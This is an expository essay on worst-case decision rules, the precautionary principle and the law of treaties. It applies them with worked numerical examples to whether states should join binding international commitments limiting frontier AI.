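# When worst-case reasoning justifies binding international AI commitments

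## Precaution, deep uncertainty and binding treaties

Worst-case reasoning means comparing options by the worst outcome each could lead to, with little or no weight given to how likely that outcome is. It matters most in policy when scientists cannot yet measure a danger, as governments found with the chemicals that thin the ozone layer, greenhouse gases and genetically modified organisms. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now raises the same difficulty. A state that joins a treaty limiting these models gives up some research, products and freedom of action that it may later want back. In exchange, it gets protection against a danger of unknown size, which some informed people think includes human extinction and others think is negligible. Governments have to decide whether to join before that dispute ends, and a government that delays the decision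 stays outside the treaty in the meantime.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The difficulty of the decision depends on what kind of thing the state does not know. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, reserved the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure, such as the one-in-six chance of throwing a six with a fair die. Fire also counts as risk. Nobody can give the chance that a particular building will burn on a particular day, but an insurer with records of thousands of similar buildings knows roughly how many will burn in a year and can budget for them. Uncertainty in Knight's strict sense begins where no such records exist. His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer can make an estimate and feel more or less sure of it, but the situation is nearly unique, so there are no similar cases to check the estimate against.

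Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, drew much the same line. He put roulette on one side and, on the other, the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years' time, of which he wrote, "We simply do not know." He added that people have to act anyway, so they behave as though they had multiplied each advantage and disadvantage by its probability and could add up the results.

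Economists call that sum the expected value. If the possible outcomes have values v₁, v₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected value is p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …, with one term for every outcome. Suppose one house in a thousand burns down each year and rebuilding a house costs $300,000. The expected loss per house is 0.001 × $300,000, or $300 a year, and an insurer that charges somewhat more than this will do well, because the losses average out over thousands of houses. Knight observed that most choices belong to a long series in which good and bad luck partly cancel, but that a decision that stakes a person's whole fortune, or life, is not part of such a series. A global catastrophe would be a case of that kind. A government can still calculate an expected value by giving the catastrophe an enormous negative value, but it can't count on losses averaging out, which is one ordinary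 reason for trusting the average.

The probabilities are a bigger problem. Suppose a limit on AI would certainly prevent a catastrophe that would do a thousand times as much harm as the limit itself. On expected value, the limit is worth having if the chance of catastrophe without it is above one in a thousand. A government would therefore sign if it put the chance at one in ten and refuse if it put it at one in a million. If it has no good grounds for preferring either figure, it can't use expected value to decide.

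Under deep uncertainty, decision-makers can name the possible outcomes but cannot give them well-founded probabilities. This is close to what Knight meant by uncertainty, although policy analysts often use the newer term more broadly. The definition in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also covers cases where experts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works or how to value the results. In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, Farber (2022) gives an example from foreign affairs, in which dealing with a leader who has a record of being capricious is a matter of risk, while dealing with a country without knowing who is in charge on any given day is a matter of deep uncertainty. Farber also briefly mentions runaway AI as an example of an event too unprecedented for anyone to quantify with confidence.

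Many economists doubt that Knightian uncertainty exists, arguing that a person can always produce a probability if pressed. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, answers with an example from the philosopher Jon Elster. A political scientist could state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on the number. The example seems to show that a stated probability can be worthless as a guide, but it leaves open how bad an estimate has to be before a government should ignore it.

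Deep uncertainty also comes in degrees, and Sunstein points out that a regulator who knows only the range of outcomes can sometimes decide without probabilities. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the regulator should adopt it, since even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. This method fails for a technology whose harms could be anything from nothing to human extinction, and whose benefits could be anything from nothing to trillions of dollars. Public argument about advanced AI looks much more like this second case. Sunstein uses the term "ignorance" for a still deeper uncertainty, in which people cannot even name the kinds of harm they face.

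### Two versions of the precautionary principle

Lawyers and diplomats faced this problem long before it arose in AI, and they usually respond with the precautionary principle. The name is misleading because it covers a family of principles. Some hold that a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction against serious harm, and others that action is required despite the uncertainty. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, describes their shared structure as a tripod made up of a kind of harm, a level of evidence and a remedy. Changing any of the three produces a different principle. For example, "If an activity might possibly cause irreversible harm, ban it" is much stricter than "If there is some scientific evidence that an activity will cause irreversible harm, replace it with an alternative where feasible."

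The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, states facing a threat of "serious or irreversible" environmental damage may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against it. States are to apply this approach according to their capabilities. The principle rules out only one reason for delay. A minister who refuses to restrict a suspect chemical can no longer argue that the science is unfinished, but can still argue that the restriction costs too much or that the damage would be minor.

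Six years later a group of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others met at Wingspread, the headquarters of an American foundation, and agreed on a more demanding version. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, published their statement as *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The statement covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if the harm would not be serious. Precautionary measures "should be taken" against such a threat even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. The proponent of the activity, not the public, bears the burden of proof. On this version the minister should act, and the manufacturer must make the case for the chemical. An easily overlooked clause softens the principle by requiring whoever applies it to examine the full range of alternatives, including doing nothing.

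Critics say that weak versions of the precautionary principle, like Rio's, are trivial, since no sensible person demands complete certainty before taking care. Steel reasonably replies that the weak version excludes a rule real governments could follow, "no regulation until harm is proved", along with any other rule that scientific doubt can paralyse. Critics of strong versions say that precautions carry their own dangers, so the principle can forbid what it recommends. Philosophers also disagree about which decision rule underlies the principle. Some identify it with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, while others prefer rules that can give the opposite advice.

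Both documents concern health and the environment, so applying either to AI extends its scope. In *Unifying the Precautionary Principle*, MacLeod sees nothing in the idea of precaution that limits it to the environment, though he expects broader versions to be much more controversial.

The remedy matters most for the question of treaties, and neither text specifies one. Both call only for "measures", which could mean a national ban, a tax, a licensing scheme or a monitoring programme. Elsewhere in the Rio Declaration, Principle 12 states that measures on global environmental problems should rest on international consensus as far as possible, but states can agree without a treaty. MacLeod compares nine formulations, and none of them prescribes a treaty as the remedy. Most call for direct regulation, two shift the burden of proof, and one would have scientists change their methods so as to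 miss fewer real harms. The nine include a 1982 UN General Assembly resolution under which activities "shall not proceed" where people do not fully understand their possible adverse effects.

### What makes a commitment binding

A binding commitment is an obligation in a treaty in force, which a state must keep under international law until it lawfully withdraws. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which contains the general rules, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, the test is whether the parties intended to create legal rights and duties.

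States usually take on such duties in stages. Once negotiators have settled a text, governments sign it. If the treaty requires ratification, signing only obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and the state can end that duty by making clear that it will not join. A state consents to be bound by the terms when it ratifies, and the interval before then gives it time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. The terms do not apply until the treaty enters into force, which commonly happens when a fixed number of states have ratified it. Some treaties also require particular kinds of state to be among them. States concluded the Vienna Convention itself in May 1969, but it did not enter into force until January 1980. Such a delay would be far too long for a treaty on frontier AI, although states may agree to apply a treaty provisionally in the meantime.

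Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith, and under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention a party cannot use its domestic law to justify a failure to do so. States outside the treaty have no obligations under it unless they consent. A treaty's obligations are legally binding, but no world government exists to compel a state to meet them.

Leaving a treaty is harder than many people assume. A party may leave as the treaty's own terms allow, or at any time if all the other parties agree. If the treaty has no exit clause, a party may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and the departing party must give at least twelve months' notice. A serious breach by one party can entitle others to suspend the treaty. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party can also invoke changed circumstances,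 but only if the parties did not foresee the change, it removes an essential basis of their consent, and it radically transforms what they still have to do.

That last rule bears directly on AI. States that accept limits early because the science is unsettled know when they sign that the science may change. If the danger later turned out to be small, they would struggle to call this unforeseen. A state that wants its obligations to loosen as knowledge improves should have the terms for that written into the treaty from the start.

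Pledges and declarations generally carry less legal weight than treaties. A government that pledges to test its AI models has usually made a political promise, which it can drop with only some embarrassment. Negotiators often choose the word "declaration" to show that they do not intend to create legal obligations. The United Nations Treaty Collection gives as an example the Rio Declaration, which contains the most famous statement of the precautionary principle. However, a declaration can still be binding. Britain and China made their 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong as a treaty, and some declarations by a single state have also created legal obligations.

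### Framework conventions and protocols

A state can also bind itself to rather little by joining a framework convention, in which states agree on aims and institutions and leave specific limits to later agreements, usually protocols. Matz-Lück (2009), in *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool*, notes that the framework convention has no legal definition but typically contains objectives, broad commitments and a general system of governance. The standard example is the ozone regime, which began with a convention in 1985 and added specific obligations through the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

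A framework convention and its protocols are all treaties that bind their parties. But states must sign and ratify each protocol separately, according to InforMEA, a United Nations information service on environmental treaties. A state can therefore join the convention and take part in its meetings without accepting any of the limits set in later protocols. An AI framework convention might require its parties to share information about dangerous incidents and meet every year, but set no limits. Knowing that states had reached a "binding" agreement on AI would therefore tell us very little unless we also knew what it required them to do.

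### Three separate questions

The argument "AI could kill everyone, so we need a treaty now" contains three claims, each of which can be true without the others: that governments should decide based on the worst case, that they should act before they know more, and that they should act through a binding treaty.

A government might reason from the worst case and act alone, licensing the largest AI models at home without negotiating with anybody. Another might reject worst-case reasoning, estimate a five per cent chance of catastrophe, and conclude from expected value that a treaty is well worth having. A third might take the worst case seriously and still wait, if it believed that the dangerous models were years away and that a limit would work as well then as now. Waiting allows time for research, which can turn deep uncertainty into ordinary risk. But the US government's guidance to its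 regulators, which Sunstein quotes, acknowledged that although agencies might defer a decision for lack of data, delay "will also have costs". A government convinced that it must act at once could begin with a pledge or a framework convention and leave the hard limits to a protocol.

The claims also need different evidence to settle them. Whether to choose by the worst case depends on how unreliable the probability estimates are and how much the safer option gives up. The case for acting now depends on how fast knowledge is improving and whether it will still be possible to act later. The case for a binding treaty depends heavily on which other governments join. If the countries building the most capable models refuse to ratify, the treaty does not bind them, even if the others had good reasons to sign.

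## When it is rational to choose by the worst case

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without trustworthy probabilities, and these rules can disagree, as in this hypothetical case. A state must decide today whether to join a permanent treaty that limits AI. Without the treaty, the outcome is worth 100 if AI proves controllable and −1,000 if it does not. With the treaty, the outcome is worth 60 either way, because the treaty blocks useful systems as well as dangerous ones.

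| | AI proves controllable | AI proves uncontrollable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No treaty | 100 | −1,000 |
| Permanent treaty | 60 | 60 |

The numbers represent how good or bad the outcomes are, so a loss of 40 is twice as bad as a loss of 20. They are illustrative, not estimates. The example is easier than any real choice because the treaty always works, causes no catastrophe of its own and never needs changing in light of new knowledge.

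A state that trusts its probabilities can use expected value. If p is the chance that AI proves uncontrollable, staying out of the treaty is worth 100(1 − p) − 1,000p, or 100 − 1,100p. This is less than the treaty's 60 when p exceeds 40/1,100, or about 3.6%. Expected value can therefore guide the choice only if the state can tell whether p is above or below 3.6%.

### Rules that need no single probability

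The statistician Abraham Wald developed maximin, and his *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) is the usual reference for it. If u(a, s) is the value of option a in scenario s, maximin selects the option whose lowest value across the scenarios is highest. The worst outcome is −1,000 without the treaty and 60 with it, so the state joins. To apply the rule, the state doesn't need to know the probability p or the exact values, only how the outcomes rank.

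Leonard Savage, another statistician, proposed minimax regret in 1951. The regret of an option in a scenario is its shortfall from the best the state could have done in that scenario:

R(a, s) = (highest value any option has in s) − u(a, s)

The state finds the largest regret each option could bring and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. If AI proves controllable, a state that joined gets 60 when it could have had 100, a regret of 40. If AI proves uncontrollable, a state that stayed out gets −1,000 when it could have had 60, a regret of 1,060. The state therefore joins under this rule too.

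Maximin and minimax regret can give different answers if the treaty is more burdensome. If it were worth −900 in both scenarios, a state using maximin would still join, because −900 is better than −1,000. A state using minimax regret would refuse, because its largest regret would be 1,000 from joining and only 100 from staying out. Under minimax regret, the decision switches when the treaty is worth −450. This is also the expected value of staying out if the two scenarios are equally likely, because with two options and two scenarios, minimax regret always gives the same answer as treating the scenarios as equally likely.

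Maximin and minimax regret also favour different choices when the precaution might fail. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate may save the lake, be unnecessary or be useless, and it will certainly harm animals that drink there. Hansson puts the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. The worst outcome of treating the lake is that it dies anyway and the animals suffer too, a total of −17, so maximin favours doing nothing. Minimax regret favours treatment, because the largest regret from treating is 5 and the largest from doing nothing is 7. Hansson thinks doing nothing is the precautionary choice. Others prefer minimax regret as a guide to precaution because it gives some weight to forgone benefits.

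Maximin can also reject the treaty if we add a third scenario, in which catastrophe comes whatever the state does and the outcome is worth −1,000 without the treaty and −1,040 with it. Joining then has the worse worst case, so a state following maximin stays out to avoid losing another 40 points in a catastrophe it can't prevent. Its largest regret from joining is still only 40, so minimax regret still favours the treaty. People who cite the worst case in favour of a treaty often assume, without saying so, that the treaty would work.

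Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who later shared a Nobel prize, suggested in 1951 that a chooser should look at the best case as well. The chooser picks a weight α between 0 and 1 and scores each option as

H(a) = α × (best value of a) + (1 − α) × (worst value of a)

When α, the weight on the best case, is 0, this rule is the same as maximin. Staying out of the treaty scores 1,100α − 1,000, while joining scores 60. Staying out scores higher only if α is above about 96.4%, so only an extreme optimist would refuse to join.

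Hurwicz also worked out what follows if a chooser refuses to use probabilities at all. It should then make no difference which scenario carries which value, or whether the chooser lists a scenario once or splits it in two. Pettigrew (2020), in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, gives a simplified proof that, under these two conditions and two milder ones, the choice between options can depend only on their best and worst outcomes. A policy that ends well in nine scenarios and disastrously in one then ranks equally with a policy that ends well in one and disastrously in nine. Pettigrew likes Hurwicz's general approach but now finds the focus on the two extremes too restrictive. This objection seems right, and it applies to maximin too.

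Few governments are quite so ignorant. A government that can't name one probability may still be able to name a range. Gilboa and Schmeidler covered this case in 1989 with a rule now known as maxmin expected utility. The chooser starts with a set C of probability distributions, works out the expected value of each option under every distribution in C, and judges the option by the lowest result:

V(a) = minimum over p in C of Σ p(s) u(a, s)

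Suppose the state puts the chance of catastrophe somewhere between 1% and 10%. Staying out is then worth between 89 and −10. The state judges staying out by the worst value, −10, and joins. If its range were 0.1% to 2%, staying out would be worth at least 78, and it would refuse. The rule reduces to ordinary expected value when the set contains a single distribution, and to maximin when it contains every possible distribution. The rule's pessimism affects the choice only when the range straddles 3.6%, because otherwise every probability in the range favors the same choice.

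Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions must choose as if by this rule. One condition, uncertainty aversion, is that a mixture of two equally good gambles is at least as good as either. For example, someone who is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black, when an urn holds balls of both colours in unknown proportions, may still prefer to pick the colour by tossing a coin, because the toss makes the chance of winning exactly one half whatever the urn holds. The theorem derives the set C from the chooser's preferences and doesn't specify which probabilities a government should put in it, so an argument about whether the chance of catastrophe is above 3.6% can easily become an argument about the highest probability in the set.

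### Harsanyi's objection

According to the economist John Harsanyi, maximin and related rules were the prevailing answer to uncertainty from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, until theorists noticed how often they gave unacceptable advice. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, illustrates this with a person who has two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York, where the person already lives. The other is an excellent job in Chicago, but taking it means catching a plane at once, with a small chance of a fatal crash. Because death is worse than a poor job, a follower of maximin has to stay in New York, however safe the plane and however good the Chicago job, and by the same reasoning should never cross a street.

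Harsanyi attributes the problem to a failure of continuity. A bad outcome should influence a decision less as its probability approaches zero, but under maximin it keeps its full influence until the probability is exactly zero. If the chance of uncontrollable AI in the treaty example were one in a billion, a state following maximin would still give up 40 points to avoid an expected loss of about a millionth of a point. Harsanyi accepts that following maximin is sometimes reasonable, but only when it yields as much expected utility as the best available choice, or almost as much.

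Defenders of maximin can fairly reply to the Chicago case that the danger of flying can be estimated from airline records. That makes it a risk in Knight's sense, and hardly anyone recommends maximin for risks. Sunstein uses the same point in his 2024 article against a related complaint, that only a person with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. The complaint assumes that the person knows the odds and ignores them, but under deep uncertainty no odds are available.

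Harsanyi's defenders would answer that people always have some degree of belief. The example of Norway in the year 3000 suggests that such a belief can be worthless as a guide. The example is a weaker reply to Harsanyi's point about continuity, because people who can't put a number on a danger often know that it is remote. A defensible version of maximin therefore needs limits on its use.

### The conditions of Rawls and Gardiner

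Harsanyi was attacking the philosopher John Rawls, who in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. Rawls argued that they would choose by maximin, but he regarded it as a rule of thumb for special circumstances. Sunstein quotes the three features Rawls thought made maximin plausible: the choosers cannot assign probabilities or are extremely unsure of them, they care very little for anything they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the options they reject have outcomes they could hardly accept. Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three held to the highest degree.

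*A core precautionary principle* (Gardiner, 2006) turns these conditions into a version of the precautionary principle and adds that the outcomes must be realistic. It opens with a choice between two gambles. In the first, the player either wins $100 or is shot. In the second, the player either wins $50 or gets a slap on the wrist. With no information about the odds, taking the second gamble looks sensible, since the player gives up only $50 to avoid any chance of being shot.

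One condition for choosing by the worst case is that there are no reliable probabilities. Sunstein describes an urn of 250 balls, some blue and some green, in which a computer has set the proportions using a program by an unknown author. A blue ball wins $1,000 and a green one loses $1,000. Anyone can bet on the draw, but the bet would reveal nothing about the urn. This case meets the condition, while the flight to Chicago does not. Gardiner gives buying insurance as an everyday example of his principle, but fire insurance also fails the condition, because insurers know the odds of a fire rather well. Householders still have good reason to buy cover, because losing a house hurts them far more, dollar for dollar, than paying the premium, and expected utility already takes account of that.

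*Little interest in further gains.* Gardiner's gamble meets this condition if the player has no great need of another $50. The Chicago job does not meet it, because an excellent career is a lot to give up. The condition is harder to apply to public policy. Gardiner thought that climate change met it because the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, was manageable compared with the possible damage. Sunstein disagrees, arguing that a country following maximin on climate would immediately spend enormous sums and would probably drive up energy prices, unemployment and poverty. They consider much the same costs but differ over how much those costs matter. The philosopher Jonathan Aldred has tried to make the condition more precise by reading it as a claim that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. On that reading, few choosers could object to maximin once they agreed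 that the outcome was that bad.

The worst case must be *an outcome that one can hardly accept*, such as being shot. Sunstein describes a case that doesn't meet this condition, in which a new technology might bring a country $2 billion a year in net benefits or cost it $10 million a year. Maximin favors a ban, because a ban costs nothing at worst. But a country can easily bear the loss of $10 million, and Sunstein suggests that in such a case it might do better to choose by the best outcome. The safe option must also be tolerable, because there is little point in guaranteeing a minimum that is itself a disaster, as with the treaty worth −900.

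Worst-case reasoning should consider only realistic outcomes. Climate change meets this condition because scientists can explain how emissions would cause the damage, whereas no known mechanism would let a new radio mast pull down the Moon. Without this condition, anybody could block any project by imagining a catastrophe. But Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already given it a very low probability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a response from the philosopher David Resnik, who would judge a threat by the scientific arguments for it, such as its coherence with other knowledge or its similarity to past cases, rather than by its probability. Resnik accepts that a threat could pass this test and still seem almost impossible, but this makes his approach vulnerable to Harsanyi's objection.

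### Sunstein's four conditions and his later doubts

In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, but names four conditions under which it becomes attractive. He thinks any one of them may be enough, whereas Rawls wanted all of his own conditions to hold at once.

The simplest condition is that the worst case is very bad and not improbable. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, staying out of the treaty has an expected value of −10, so the state should join. With a 1% chance, the expected value is 89, so it should not. Another condition is that the worst case is highly improbable but so bad that avoiding it is still worthwhile. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000 does not meet this condition, because staying out is still worth about 99. If the catastrophe were a thousand times worse, staying out would be worth about −900. Expected value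 justifies the choice in both conditions without any appeal to maximin, so Harsanyi could have accepted either of them.

Sunstein's third condition concerns "fat tails", meaning that very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. An example would be a virus that, if it escaped from a laboratory, would either die out within days or spread round the world, with hardly anything in between. Car accidents are the opposite, since dented doors far outnumber deaths. A regulator who planned for a typical accident would do reasonably well with cars and very badly with the virus. Fat tails are a good reason to study the worst case closely, but the regulator must still weigh the danger against the cost of the precaution.

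The remaining condition, Knightian uncertainty, is the only one of the four that gives a regulator reason to go beyond expected value. The urn with the hidden proportions meets it, unlike the Chicago flight. Even under Knightian uncertainty, Sunstein says only that maximin "may make sense", and he warns that eliminating a danger can also eliminate a "miracle", a small or unknown chance of an extraordinary benefit.

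By 2024 Sunstein was less sure how much this last condition could justify, and he described part of his article as a mildly desperate request for help. One worry is that the condition limits maximin to trivial cases, where nobody needs a theory. If a government could remove an unknown danger of catastrophe for $1, for example, it obviously should. Real precautions are expensive, and Sunstein concludes that maximin is of practical interest only if it can justify costly measures, in which case the requirement to care little for gains has to be dropped. The cases that most clearly meet Rawls's conditions are therefore those where the answer was already obvious. In the treaty example, giving up 40 is not trivial, though it is small beside 1,060, and the conditions include no cut-off for deciding whether it is small enough.

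Sunstein also thinks that pure uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often say that the chance of a catastrophe lies between, for example, 1% and 5%, even if they can't say more. For the treaty, that range would include 3.6%, so a cautious state following Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would join, but a bolder state might not.

His most practical objection is about budgets. Suppose a society faces ten, twenty or a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many lesser but still terrible hazards, some of which have a 90% chance of happening. It could remove any one of these dangers, but only at great expense. Under maximin, it would spend first on removing the possible catastrophes, and it may have nothing left for the hazards that are almost certain to happen. Anyone who uses worst-case reasoning to argue for an AI treaty has to explain why AI should come ahead of the other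 dangers.

Sunstein suggests that regulators, instead of following a rule, ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes and what they would lose by avoiding it. They can often answer both roughly without knowing any probabilities. If one option offers 10 at best and −5 at worst, and another offers 15 and −6, it matters whether the step from −5 to −6 is a minor annoyance or the difference between life and death. He admits that decision theory cannot supply the judgement needed in the hardest cases. He still thinks it reasonable to take strong measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability if waiting to learn more would be imprudent, even though some precautions may be wasted.

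### Is a special rule needed at all?

The philosopher Mariam Thalos denies that any single rule could do what Gardiner wants. In *There is no core to precaution*, Thalos (2009) compares precaution to navigation, in which people use different safeguards at different stages, from first meeting a problem to resolving it. These practices don't overlap and nobody can rank them from weak to strong, so Thalos sees no sense in placing a core principle in the middle of such a scale. This usefully corrects the idea that applying maximin is enough to make a government careful, but it helps less with deciding whether to join a treaty. Monitoring and emergency planning may come before and after that decision, but the government must still either join or not.

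Greg Bognar's criticism is more damaging because he accepts that Gardiner's principle gives the right answers but argues that it is redundant. His alternative is to treat every scenario as equally likely when nobody has reason to think otherwise, and then maximise expected utility. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bognar finds that this gives the same results as Gardiner's principle wherever that principle applies, and also covers many other cases. The treaty example supports him, since at even odds staying out is worth −450 and the state joins.

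The weak point in Bognar's redundancy argument is the assumption that all scenarios are equally likely. Suppose an analyst splits "AI proves controllable" into fifty scenarios and leaves "AI proves uncontrollable" as one. The chance of catastrophe is then one in fifty-one, or about 2%, and the state should stay out. The chance is that low only because of how the analyst divided the scenarios. Hansson uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating unknown odds as if they were the known odds of a casino. Bognar's argument therefore holds only for people who can agree on the list of scenarios.

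Bognar (2011) also argues, in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Climate Change Policy*, that prioritarianism captures the precautionary approach. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. Preventing a famine therefore counts for more than giving an equal benefit to people who are already comfortable. Unlike maximin, prioritarianism lets a large enough gain to the better off outweigh a small gain to the worst off, so the losses a precaution causes always count.

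### Unknown odds or bad outcomes?

Rawls, Gardiner and Sunstein all make ignorance of the probabilities central to the case for maximin. The philosopher Lara Buchak disputes this starting point in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), and distinguishes two attitudes that could lead someone to focus on the worst case. Ambiguity-aversion is a dislike of unknown probabilities, which leads a person to decide as if they were unfavourable. Risk-avoidance means giving extra weight to worse outcomes even when the probabilities are known. Buchak argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle because it picks out the ethical facts that ought to matter to the principle's supporters.

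Suppose scientists in the treaty example established that the chance of catastrophe was exactly 2.5%. A state that had favoured the treaty only because it disliked unknown odds would no longer have a reason to join, since staying out would have an expected value of 72.5 and joining only 60. A state that cared especially about what would happen to people in a catastrophe would have as much reason to worry as before. Most people who defend precaution probably think they do so for the second reason.

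Buchak's own theory makes this attitude exact. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving*, lists an option's outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ, and adds up the steps between them:

REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(chance of getting at least xᵢ) × [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)], for i from 2 to n

REU stands for risk-weighted expected utility. The function r turns the chance of getting at least a given improvement into the weight on that improvement. If r(q) = q, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A risk-avoidant person might use r(q) = q², which gives an improvement with a 50% chance a weight of only 25%. For a state that stays out of the treaty, the worst outcome is −1,000 and the possible improvement is 1,100. If the chance of the worst outcome is p, staying out is worth −1,000 + 1,100(1 − p)². This falls below 60, the value of joining, when p passes about 1.8%, which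 is half the earlier threshold. A state that knows the chance is 2.5% therefore joins.

Maximin is the extreme case, in which r is zero for every probability below 1. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, rejects it as unreasonable because it gives no weight to the possibility that things go well. She suggests, though she calls the numbers speculative, that a reasonable person could care up to about five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half. The function r(q) = q^2.5 comes close to that limit. It lowers the treaty threshold to about 1.5%, so even a state near the limit of reasonable caution would refuse the treaty if it knew that the chance of catastrophe was 1%. Harsanyi's continuity objection does not apply to a rule of this kind, because the weight on the catastrophe shrinks as its probability does.

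Differences in attitude to risk matter most in a choice that people make only once and that could end very badly. Offered a long series of coin flips that each pay $10 or nothing, or a series that each pay a certain $4, cautious and bold people alike would take the first, since it will almost certainly average about $5 a flip. If there is only one flip, cautious people may prefer the certain $4 while bold people gamble. Buchak gives a climate example in which an "industrious" policy carries a 5% chance of an outcome worth −10,000 to future people and a 95% chance of one worth 500. A precautionary policy cuts the chance of disaster to 1% but yields nothing otherwise. The industrious policy has the higher expected value, at −25 compared with −100. Under the risk-averse weighting r(q) = q^2.5, the precautionary policy ranks higher, at about −248 compared with −764.

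On this view both policies could be reasonable, so a government has to decide whose attitude to risk to adopt. Buchak proposes that anyone choosing for people whose attitudes are unknown should assume they are as cautious as is reasonable. In her example, a carpool driver with broken seat belts needs the passengers' permission to drive without fixing them, but not to arrive late because of the repair. Nobody can ask future people what risks they would accept, so Buchak thinks governments should be very cautious on their behalf. She admits that she can't explain why caution should be the default. Her proposal won't persuade someone who thinks future people would be just as entitled to complain about being denied a great benefit, and the benefits of AI could be large.

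If Buchak is right, worst-case reasoning doesn't require ignorance of the probabilities, and better science doesn't automatically weaken the case for precaution. The cost of a treaty would always count, and supporters would have to defend a particular degree of caution. But risk-avoidance doesn't solve the problem of unknown probabilities, because r has to be applied to a probability. A state can combine risk-avoidance with caution about unknown probabilities by applying r at the least favourable probability in each option's range. If the range is 1% to 3%, staying out is worth 67 at 3% on ordinary expected value, so the state refuses the treaty. With r(q) = q², staying out is worth only 35 at 3%, so the state joins.

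## When both action and inaction could end in catastrophe

People who make worst-case arguments for a treaty usually consider only the catastrophe it is meant to prevent, but precautions can also lead to disaster. If the mere possibility of disaster is enough to forbid a technology, it may also be enough to forbid the precaution.

### The self-defeat objection

In 2002, the philosopher Neil Manson argued against what he called the catastrophe principle, under which the bare possibility of a catastrophe is enough to require a precaution. He pointed out that any precaution might also, for all anyone knows, lead to catastrophe in the long run, so the principle forbids the precaution along with the activity. Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that his argument parallels a well-known objection to Pascal's wager. The seventeenth-century mathematician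 Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because unbelievers risk eternal suffering, and the burden of believing is trivial by comparison. Critics reply that, for all anyone knows, God rewards people who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe only to be on the safe side. Belief is then as dangerous as unbelief, so the wager gives no reason to choose either.

Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, reaches a similar conclusion while counting only dangers that have some scientific plausibility. He finds that regulating and not regulating usually both carry such dangers. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal. Requiring long drug trials protects patients from bad drugs, but other patients may die waiting for good ones.

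The cost of a rule can itself cause deaths, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. A proposal to tighten the American limit on arsenic in drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives annually. Some economists estimate that every $7 million of regulatory cost leads to one death, which would mean almost 30 deaths a year from this rule. Others put the figure at $50 million, and Sunstein doesn't endorse any of the estimates. He argues that a strong precautionary principle must count such deaths as a possible harm, so it forbids every option, including doing nothing. He thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of a decision's effects, and losses from something new stand out more than benefits they never receive.

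### A treaty that can end in disaster

In the treaty example, joining always gave the state 60. Suppose joining could also lead to −1,000, because a party secretly breaks the treaty and builds a dangerous system, or because other parties go to war to enforce it. The worst outcome is then −1,000 whether or not the state joins, so maximin ranks the two options equally.

Hurwicz's rule now favours staying out. The worst outcomes are equal, so the choice depends on the best outcomes, which are 100 for staying out and 60 for joining. Under minimax regret, the result depends on how the treaty fails. If a hidden breach leads to a catastrophe that would have happened anyway, the state has no reason to regret joining. But if the treaty causes a war in a world where AI would have proved controllable, the regret from joining is 1,100. The largest regret from staying out is still 1,060, so the rule favours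 staying out, however unlikely the war is.

Expected value can still separate the options. Let p be the chance of disaster without the treaty and q the chance with it, including any new dangers the treaty creates. Staying out is worth 100 − 1,100p, and joining is worth 60 − 1,060q. If p is 5%, staying out is worth 45, so the state should join only if q is below 15/1,060, or about 1.4%. The treaty therefore has to remove over 70% of the danger. It can be much less reliable if the danger is greater:

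| Chance of disaster without the treaty | Value of staying out | Joining is better if the chance of disaster with the treaty is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 45 | 1.4% |
| 10% | −10 | 6.6% |
| 20% | −120 | 17.0% |

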